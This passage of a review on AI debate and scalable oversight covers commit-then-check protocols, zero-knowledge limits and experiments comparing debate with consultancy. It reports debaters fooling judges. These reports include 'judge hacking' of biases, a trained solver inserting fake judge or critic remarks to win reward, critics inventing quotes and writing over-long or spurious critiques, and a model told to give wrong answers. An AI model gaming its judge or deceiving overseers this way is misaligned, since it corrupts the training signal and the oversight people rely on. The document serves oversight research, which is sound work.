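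In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a protocol that keeps the splitting but avoids most of this work. Alice first answers the question. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice breaks her current claim into $q$ subclaims and states for each one whether it is true or false.
2. A fixed rule $M$, which everyone agreed on beforehand, combines these values into a verdict. If the verdict differs from her claim, she loses.
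3. Bob checks how easily a few errors among her values could reverse the verdict. If it is too easy, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend the value she gave it in the next round.

After $d$ rounds a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with the value she gave it.

Alice must commit to her values before Bob makes his random draw. She learns the result before she splits the next claim, but this does no harm because she must commit to new values before he draws again.

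### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with an AI agent doing social science research. The agent makes a statistical assumption, which everyone has agreed to accept if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice marks 66 of them as supporting the assumption. If a majority of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are false. Bob draws one of the 66 at random and catches a false mark with probability at least $17/66$, or about 26%. If Alice marks only 50, as few as one of her marks may be false, and Bob's minimum chance of catching a false mark falls to $1/50$, or 2%.

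| Papers Alice marks as supporting | Fewest false marks if there is no majority | Guaranteed chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

With 66 marks, ten independent draws catch Alice about 95% of the time, but with 50 marks, Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. A claim of 50 papers out of 99 may be true, but a single misjudged paper would overturn it. The third step of the protocol makes Alice lose when her argument is that fragile, so Bob doesn't have to check every paper.

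Now suppose Alice can see the draw before she marks anything. Bob's random number is 23, so he will check the 23rd paper on her list. She puts a paper that really supports the assumption in that place and fills the rest of the list as she likes. As long as at least one paper supports the assumption, Bob never catches her. The 26% guarantee no longer holds, even if Alice marks more papers.

An occasional leak does much less damage. If Alice sees one draw in ten, independently of everything else, Bob still catches her with probability at least $0.9\times 17/66$, or 23%.

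### Fractional block sensitivity

For a majority vote, Bob can give every marked paper the same chance. Other rules need unequal chances. Li and colleagues find these using a quantity from query complexity theory, which studies how many entries of an input an algorithm must read.

Let $z$ be Alice's list of values. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing all their values in $z$ would change the verdict. When Alice defends a false claim and passes the second step, the subclaims she misstated form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would give the true verdict. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he wants odds that give every sensitive block a good chance.

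He assigns each subclaim a weight $t_i\ge 0$, requires every sensitive block to have a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)=\min\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{q}t_i \;:\; t_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

This minimum is the fractional block sensitivity of the rule $M$ at $z$. It can be found by solving a linear program, since the sum to be minimized and the constraints are both linear in the weights. Bob then draws subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. Any block Alice falsifies has total weight at least 1, so Bob draws a subclaim from it with probability at least $1/\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)$.

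With 66 marked papers, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 marked papers. Bob gives each marked paper a weight of $1/17$ and every other paper a weight of 0. The total is $66/17\approx 3.9$, and the chance of a hit is $17/66$, as before. If all $q$ subclaims must hold, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is $q$.

The program can improve on an even draw when the rule is mixed. Suppose the assumption needs both the majority and a correct data file. The data file is a sensitive block on its own, so it gets a weight of 1, and each of the 66 papers keeps its $1/17$, for a total of $83/17$. Bob checks the data file with probability $17/83$ and each paper with probability $1/83$, so he catches either kind of lie at least 20% of the time. If he drew evenly from the 67 items, he would catch a lie about the data file only 1.5% of the time.

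A second linear program shows that no other odds would do better. It assigns weights $w_B\ge 0$ to the sensitive blocks and makes their sum as large as possible, while the blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together:

$$\max\Big\{\sum_B w_B \;:\; w_B\ge 0,\;\; \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every subclaim } i\Big\}.$$

Both programs have the same optimal value, by the duality theorem of linear programming. If Alice picks the block she falsifies with probabilities proportional to the $w_B$, each subclaim is false with probability at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}_z(M)$, so no way of drawing a subclaim gives Bob a better chance of finding a false one. The weights $w_B$ also let Bob prove that an argument is too fragile. If 50 papers are marked, for example, he can point out that any one of them would overturn the majority by itself.

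The first program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and there are more than $10^{15}$ ways to choose 17 papers from 66. Symmetry gives the answer immediately for a majority vote, but Bob might find the program hard to solve for a complicated rule with many subclaims, so simple rules are an advantage.

### How many debates are enough

Let $\rho$ be the highest sensitivity the protocol allows. If Alice is defending a false claim in one round and passes both checks, she has to defend another false claim in the next round with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ rounds the chances multiply, and a person rejects the false subclaim at the end, so

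$$P(\text{Alice loses})\;\ge\;\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ this is 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can reject an answer after a single loss. Repeating the debate 293 times exposes a false answer with 99% probability and requires at most 293 human judgments. In general, on the order of $\rho^d\log n$ repetitions are enough for a question of length $n$. Alice may remember Bob's earlier draws, because each new draw is independent of them.

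Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols can't do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole argument tree, can talk to Alice, and can learn a human judgment only by asking for it. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and no two questions at the bottom are the same. A checker who is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whether the claim is true or false, then needs at least

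$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

judgments. For $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and an error rate of 1%, that is 63.

The proof starts from an argument whose claim is true and a set of bottom questions whose answers, if changed, would make the claim false. The set can be chosen so that the checker's $m$ questions include one from it with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. Until the checker asks a question from the set, it can't tell the false argument from the true one.

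Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound, even though its judge asks only one question, because the bound also counts the judgments that Bob predicts for himself, and there he predicts all of them. The bound holds only if the questions differ, since a single judgment settles every branch if they all end in the same question.

A protocol could get around the bound if it used more than the answers to questions. The classical single-prover proofs do this by using the computation's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment. They leave open whether Bob could gain from being able to solve the same problems as Alice.

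### Less knowledge for Bob, more secrecy

In prover-estimator debate, a good Bob is fitted to one fixed Alice, and the guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. In the newer protocol, the same way of drawing works against every Alice and on every question. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does.

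Committing before the check also works against a prover who knows where the flaw is. Suppose Alice remembers exactly which 17 of her 66 marks are false. Bob's chance of drawing one is still 17/66, because she can't use that knowledge once the marks are on record. Bob doesn't need access to her thoughts or to know whether any subclaim is true. He only needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim. Alice, however, must not have access to whatever produces his draw.

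The protocol doesn't let an honest debater win with more true answers than prover-estimator debate does. The sensitivity $\rho$ is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, so an honest Alice still loses if all her arguments are fragile. She also has to know the right value of every subclaim she lists.

Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side has a dominant strategy, but they haven't trained any models. A single debate gives a weak signal. For example, with $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, a lying Alice might win 63 of 64 debates, while an honest one wins all 64.

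### Draws, rules and judgments

Alice must not be able to predict the draws, even if she never sees them. If Bob always checks papers from the first half of her list, she can learn during training to put all 17 false marks in the second half. It would be safer to record her values first and then take the draw from a source outside both models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly used outside randomness, instead of numbers from the debaters' copies, when they formalized the theorem about disagreeing raters in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

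Everyone must also accept the rule $M$ before the debate, and a person must be able to see that a proposed split is valid. In the example with 99 papers, the assumption has to be justified whenever a majority of the papers are correct and support it. If the whole field has overlooked the same problem, the conclusion can be wrong even when every mark is accurate, and random checks of the marks wouldn't reveal the error.

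*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the proofs for doubly-efficient debate and for its single-prover alternative treat human judgments as correct by definition. Real judges rely on prior beliefs and biases, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit these. If the judge would wrongly accept ten of Alice's 17 false papers, Bob's chance of catching her falls from 26% to 11%. If she can find 17 false papers that the judge would accept, his chance falls to zero, however well Bob hides his draw.

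Random mistakes are harmful too. If the judge gets the final subclaim wrong 5% of the time, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates, and a lying Alice with $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ may lose only 6.4%. The judge can no longer reject an answer after one loss, and needs several thousand debates instead of 293 to tell an honest Alice from a lying one. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate in 2024, they listed bias in human judgments as an open problem and asked whether a protocol could tolerate wrong answers to a limited set of questions.

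### One prover and no opponent

*How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026) removes the second debater, on the grounds that debate needs two equally capable models and the right incentives for one of them to be truthful. Instead, a single prover runs the whole computation and records every question it would ask a person, along with the answer. It then sends the verifier a Merkle hash of the record, a short fingerprint that lets the prover reveal single entries later but not change them.

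The prover next gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier waits for this proof before choosing a few entries at random. It then has the prover reveal them and asks a person the same questions. As with Bob's draw, the prover must not be able to predict this choice.

The verifier can miss a few false answers, so the result must not depend on them. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. The verifier then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ checks. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a prover who claims a false result must have falsified more than 1% of the answers. The chance that 300 random checks miss all the false answers is then less than 5%.

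The fingerprint is secure only against provers with realistic computing power. Another version works against provers with unlimited power, and its design shows why the commitment is necessary. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a prover could hear what the verifier asks for and then choose among several slightly different versions of its earlier answers. The design prevents this by requiring the prover to send checksums (short summaries of the answers) at the start.

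No single-prover protocol of this kind can work for every computation. If the answers are random and the result depends on each of them, the verifier has to check them all. One exception is when the source of answers behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the verifier can expose a false record by asking about one random point. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment has it.

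Li and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon$-robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight and $\rho$ is at most about $1/\varepsilon$. Their protocol allows uneven weights and lets Alice split claims during the debate, whereas the single prover needs a complete description of the computation at the start. *How to Avoid Debate* contains no experiments and does not establish which realistic tasks are robust enough.

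## Experiments in which the judge sees only part of the evidence

Experiments with people and language models mostly limit what the judge may know, whereas the proofs limit what a debater may know when it makes a statement. In the experiments, both debaters usually get the question, any text it refers to and the transcript, and neither reads the other's private reasoning. Researchers keep this fixed while they hide a text from the judge, use a weaker judge or remove one of the debaters. Such experiments test debate in the setting where the information constraint on debaters matters, but they can't measure the constraint's effect because they don't vary it.

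Measuring the effect of seeing an opponent's notes would require showing debaters those notes in some debates but not in others, while giving the judge the same kind of transcript in both. No published experiment seems to have done this, although two comparisons come close. One, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, is between sequential and simultaneous turns, and the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly. With sequential turns, the second debater sees one more argument before replying, but the judge reads that argument too, so it isn't private.

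The other comparison varies what debaters know about the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), language models judged debates while playing people with particular backgrounds and opinions. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew who they were addressing, and 77.3% when they didn't.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with language models. It needs four conditions: neither debater can read the other's notes, only the honest one can, only the dishonest one can, or both can. If judges are normally right 76% of the time, about 1,050 debates per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 81%.

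### From pixels to stories

In the 2018 digit experiment, debaters chose which pixels to show the judge but couldn't fake them. The judge recognized 88.9% of the digits when debaters chose the six pixels and the liar committed to its digit first, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were random.

Later researchers replaced the picture with a story, usually from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates between people, which did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4.

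Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy as a baseline, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant has 50% accuracy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can point to that evidence.

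### What a verified quote adds

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeats the experiment with stronger language models, using science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, a software tool checks it against the story and labels it verified if the words match exactly, and unverified otherwise. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Each debater writes three arguments of at most 150 words, so the judge reads no more than 900 words in all.

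At the start, $h$, which is what the judge has seen, contains none of the story. When the tool verifies a passage, $h$ gains the reliable fact that those words occur in the story. A later argument can rely on that fact even under the strict version of the information constraint. Only the debaters can see the rest of the story, and each of them can use all of it.

A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. Suppose the story contains the sentence "The ship was safe, or so the captain claimed." A debater can quote "The ship was safe" and have it labeled as a match. The opponent can then quote the whole sentence, but a consultancy has no opponent to do this.

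Debaters can also make claims without quoting anything. They might say what a character wanted, for instance, or that the story never mentions a second ship. A single quote can disprove a claim that something is missing from the story, though no short quote can prove one. Quotes help much less when the answer depends on the story's tone or on many small hints.

The researchers compared how often judges chose the right one of two answers:

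| What the judge gets | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more (estimate) |

Debate closed about 62% of the gap between the model's accuracy without the story and its accuracy with the full text. The last human figure, 89%, comes from an earlier study of readers with access to the text. Human judges in debates came close to it, but readers would probably score higher on these questions, because the researchers kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

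To imitate training, the researchers also generated up to sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that a language model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but the developers had already trained the models to be honest, which may have weakened whichever debater had to lie.

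The researchers also warn that the results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. Even with quotes, the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was a weak argument from the honest debater, who had usually chosen quotes badly.

### Reasoning that only the debater sees

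In most recent experiments, the judge never sees the reasoning debaters do before they speak. The debaters in the story experiment write in a scratchpad that no other player can read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also hide each player's reasoning from the judge and the opponent in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The strict rule allows hidden reasoning that uses only what the judge has seen, because such reasoning is part of computing $f$. The debaters in the story experiment break the rule with or without a scratchpad, because they have read the story.

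Notes that a debater keeps between rounds are harder to classify. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its notes may record a choice that nobody could reconstruct from the transcript. The model's next statement depends on private information if the model reads those notes, but not if it discards them and starts again from the transcript.

The simplest design in the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to the strict rule. The judge reads the whole problem, and each player speaks only once, so no notes carry over. However, the same network plays both sides, so each player may be good at predicting the other's reasoning even though it can't read it.

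Judges can't reliably infer a debater's beliefs from its visible argument. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a judge compared arguments that four models had written for and against their own prior beliefs. For all four models, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Reading a debater's private reasoning might reveal more. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the plan, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

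### When the judge can read everything

Debate may have helped in the story experiments only because the debaters showed the judge passages it couldn't otherwise see. If so, the results don't show that debate helps a judge check an argument too difficult for it to assess alone.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tests debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions with images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

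When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with no help. All the judges did even better when they were given the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but barely better than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 improved significantly with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

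The objection therefore explains much of the gain in the story experiments. Retrieval is still useful if the evidence is too long for a judge to read, as it would be for the questions about the entire internet that Irving and colleagues had in mind. The researchers also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage in these tests.

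The choice of baseline also matters. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On the tasks with a hidden article, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could reach 88% accuracy by always agreeing. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. But they caught far fewer of the wrong answers in consultancy. This is a serious problem for training, because the developer would be rewarding the model for its mistakes.

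### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the strongest evidence that debate can help when nothing is hidden. The judge sees the whole task and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The experimenters can check every answer automatically.

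A strong model proposes and defends an answer. The same model also plays a critic, which states whether it agrees and why. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong in either condition.

The researchers score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

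| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
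| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic recognized wrong answers better than the judge did alone and the judge kept checking for itself. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written. The experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points.

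Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could then work through that case. Extra argument without a critic did not help. On the programming problems, one judge did no better with two independent consultants than with one, and the other did worse.

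Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing all later speeches changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings. One critique may therefore be enough at deployment, although further rounds might still matter for training.

The gain depends heavily on the baseline. With a simpler judge prompt, the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, because the original prompt had made the judge worse at consultancy. With a judge as large as the debaters, it fell to 3.3 points. In both cases consultancy improved and debate stayed about the same.

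The judges weren't retrieving hidden text here, so the objection in its simple form fails. But in the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic itself. They may have been relying partly on the critic's agreement or disagreement, which is informative only if the critic is free to agree. If it objects to every answer, then

$$P(\text{answer correct}\mid\text{critic objects}) = P(\text{answer correct}),$$

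and only the content of the objection can help the judge.

Training a critic for a zero-sum game discourages it from conceding. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The results with untrained critics therefore don't show whether a critic trained to win would help judges as much. They also cover only five pairings, too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from that of general differences in ability.

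### A judge who can check a few facts

In an experiment posted on a forum in 2026, checking some of the debaters' claims made the judge perform worse.

The experiment used page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The judge, either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw the debate but not the description. It could then ask another model with access to the description whether particular claims were true, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

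The dishonest debater won this often:

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The first four rows each cover 318 debates. The judges read the same transcripts each time, so the difference came from the checking, not from the quality of the debates. The increase for the 70B judge is unlikely to be chance, but the small judge's change from zero questions to one could easily be. The last row covers only 39 debates, and a judge that is wrong 7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all of them right.

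The larger judge usually went wrong because it got a bad answer to its question. For example, it asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The model answering the question said no, and the judge decided against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often chose to check a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that the whole argument was sound.

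Both debaters had committed to their statements before the judge asked anything, as the proofs about random checks require. In the protocols those proofs describe, a fixed rule determines what each checked claim means for the conclusion. Here the judge had to decide that itself, and often did so badly. A judge can likewise misjudge how much a verified quote matters, because verification confirms only that the words are genuine.

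Better answers to the judge's questions might remove the larger model's main problem. The experiment also didn't include consultancy or test how often judges could guess the answers without a debate, so it doesn't show how much debate contributed to the 70B judge's 98% accuracy with no checks.

### Judges with strong opinions

Human judges bring prior beliefs to a debate. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. The participants first gave their own verdict, then talked with two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant. The debaters and consultants had reference sources they could cite.

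Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but only about half of that gap came from debate improving their accuracy. Most of the rest came from consultants lowering it from 63.4% to 55.9%. For sceptical judges, the 4.7-point difference in favour of debate wasn't statistically significant.

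The consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. They persuaded judges who had started out wrong 74.7% of the time when arguing for the truth, and judges who had started out right about half the time when arguing for a falsehood. Debate misled mainstream judges less often. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues did not include a group that read the sources without any AI system arguing about them, so their result shows that two opposing advisers were safer than one unreliable adviser, but not that debate was better than reading the sources alone.

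The language models that played human judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. They would still be poor substitutes for people in such experiments, because their verdicts after a debate matched those of the human judges they played only 66.1% of the time, and a coin toss would match 50% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and hides no text. The experimenters recorded the judges' beliefs but did not reveal them to the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement after debate is large, but it left the judges only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

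The researchers also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0, so it provides no evidence of a change. The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

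These human results don't fully answer the retrieval objection either. The debaters knew facts about the topics that the judges didn't, even though nobody hid a text from the judges. The judges also had no tool to verify quotes, so they had to decide which of those facts to believe.

### What training adds

Most of these experiments use models that were not trained to debate. Arnesen and colleagues were among the first to train debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They had models debate copies of themselves about the QuALITY stories, defending the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained this way.

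Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate helps when the judge's verdict also trains the model to solve problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw the full problem but not the correct answer. In one version, Alice submitted a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the other, Bob criticized the solution before the judge decided, and he was rewarded when Alice lost.

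Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Because the judge had the whole problem, this gain couldn't have come from the debaters revealing a hidden text.

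This success required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

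Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and was limited to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely made up quotes, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see both the problem and the solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. A tool that checks quotes for an exact match would have exposed the invented ones, so such a tool can be useful even when the judge can see the whole text.

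## Proofs and arguments about what a debate discloses

Some evidence, such as a quote from a science-fiction story, is harmless to show the judge, but other evidence is private. Suppose Alice, a debater, has read a roofer's medical record and claims that he is fit to work at heights. The judge works for the roofer's employer, who is allowed to learn whether he is fit, but not what the record says. Alice's proof rests on the record, so she has to either show it or rely on other evidence, such as the roofer's clean accident history, which may not be enough.

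The judge decides from the transcript alone. If Alice writes the same messages whatever the record contains, the judge will reach the same verdict for a healthy roofer and one who has seizures. For the verdict to depend on the record, the transcript must depend on it too, so anyone who reads the transcript learns something about the record, at best only that the roofer is fit.

### Hiding the record from the judge

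Cryptographers call this best case zero knowledge. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues asked whether it is possible when checking a claim requires human judgment. They write Alice's claim as

$$\exists w:\; D^f(x,w)=1.$$

Here $w$ is the record, $f$ is a physician who answers medical questions, and $D$ is the procedure for questioning the physician and deciding whether the answers support the conclusion. The public input $x$ contains the conclusion and specifies whose record it concerns. If $x$ didn't specify whose record, the claim would be trivial, because somebody's record is bound to support the conclusion. Cryptographers call $w$ a witness, meaning the data that make the claim true.

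A protocol has zero knowledge if a program without the witness could have produced everything the verifier sees. This is possible for claims that a computer can check without asking anyone. Suppose Alice wants to prove that she can colour a graph with three colours so that no line has the same colour at both ends, without showing her colouring, which is the witness. She swaps the three colours around at random and puts each point's colour in a sealed envelope. The verifier picks a line at random and opens the envelopes for its two ends. If Alice is honest, he sees two different colours. The random swap makes every such pair equally likely, so he learns nothing about the colouring. If she is lying, at least one line has matching ends. With 100 lines, he has at least a 1% chance of finding one in each round, so after 1,000 rounds with fresh swaps, her chance of going undetected is less than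 one in 20,000. In practice, a cryptographic commitment replaces the envelopes.

Every problem in NP can be translated into such a colouring problem, so the method works for any claim with a short proof that a computer can check.

Witness hiding is a weaker requirement. The verifier may learn parts of the record but must not be able to produce a complete record that passes the check.

### Why the verifier has to ask

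The envelopes don't help if the check depends on a physician's judgment. The verifier can see for himself that red differs from blue, but he has to ask whether the physician would approve the record, and his question contains the record. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this in general, since some computations have no witness-hiding protocol, even one that lets the verifier work much longer than the computation takes.

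Their proof replaces the physician with an oracle that gives random answers. These answers form a table with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row stands for a possible record, each column for a question, and each entry is a random bit, where 0 means no objection. Alice claims that some row contains only zeros, and the label of that row is the witness. Any given row is all zeros with probability $2^{-m}$, so searching for one without knowing its label is infeasible. With $m=100$, checking a billion rows succeeds with probability less than $10^{-21}$.

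Suppose no row passes. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros, and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would. The verifier should reject her claim. But if that row really did contain only zeros, an honest prover would send the same messages, and he should accept. The two tables differ only in that row, so he can't tell them apart without asking about one of its entries, and to do that he needs the row's label, which is the witness.

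Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an honest prover fails, $\beta$ the probability that a false claim passes, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that someone who has seen everything the verifier saw can name a valid witness. Then

$$\alpha+\beta+\varepsilon\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^m}\Big)^{2^m}\;>\;0.36$$

for large $m$. The middle expression is the probability that no row passes. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1% each, $\varepsilon$ is at least 34%. This is worse than it looks, because the proof only counts leaks from tables in which exactly one row passes, and only about 37% of tables are like that. In those tables, the witness gets out more than nine times out of ten.

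The single-prover protocol with random checks has the same difficulty, because the verifier reads the questions he checks. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a secret drug molecule. A question about whether a molecule with a certain structure binds to its target reveals the whole structure.

### Adding an opponent

A second debater can reduce the work of checking, but doesn't make privacy possible. If both debaters have the record, either could be dishonest and paste it into the transcript. Chiesa and colleagues therefore give the record only to Alice. Bob and the judge get the public claim and may consult the physician.

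The record then has to stay hidden from Bob and the judge together, because Bob could otherwise work it out and pass it to the judge. Chiesa and colleagues require only a minimal form of privacy. When Bob and the judge both follow the rules, they must not be able to reconstruct a valid record from the transcript and their own random choices.

Debate cannot hide the record from both Bob and the judge for every computation. A single verifier could run Bob's program himself and then apply the judge's rule, leaving Alice with no opponent. She would convince him if her claim is true, because an honest Alice has to win against every opponent, including this Bob, and fail if it is false, because an honest Bob beats every dishonest Alice. The verifier knows what Bob and the judge would have known between them, so if the debate hid the record from them, this protocol would hide it from him. The table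 shows that no such protocol can do this for every computation.

The result also conflicts with Irving's requirement that Bob have access to Alice's thoughts or context in prover-estimator debate. Here her context includes the medical record, so giving Bob access would end the record's confidentiality.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation, but leaves open whether a particular medical assessment can stay private. Real physicians don't answer at random, and some of their judgments follow known rules. If the roofer's blood pressure only has to be below a certain limit, a computer can apply that rule to a record the clinic has signed, and the envelope method works again. The theorem also covers only debates in which an honest Bob needs a realistic amount of computing time, since the verifier has to do Bob's work, so it doesn't apply to the older protocols for debaters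 with unlimited computing power.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way around the obstacle, in which the physician digitally signs each question and answer. Anyone can check the signature, but only the physician can produce it, so the judge can confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the physician.

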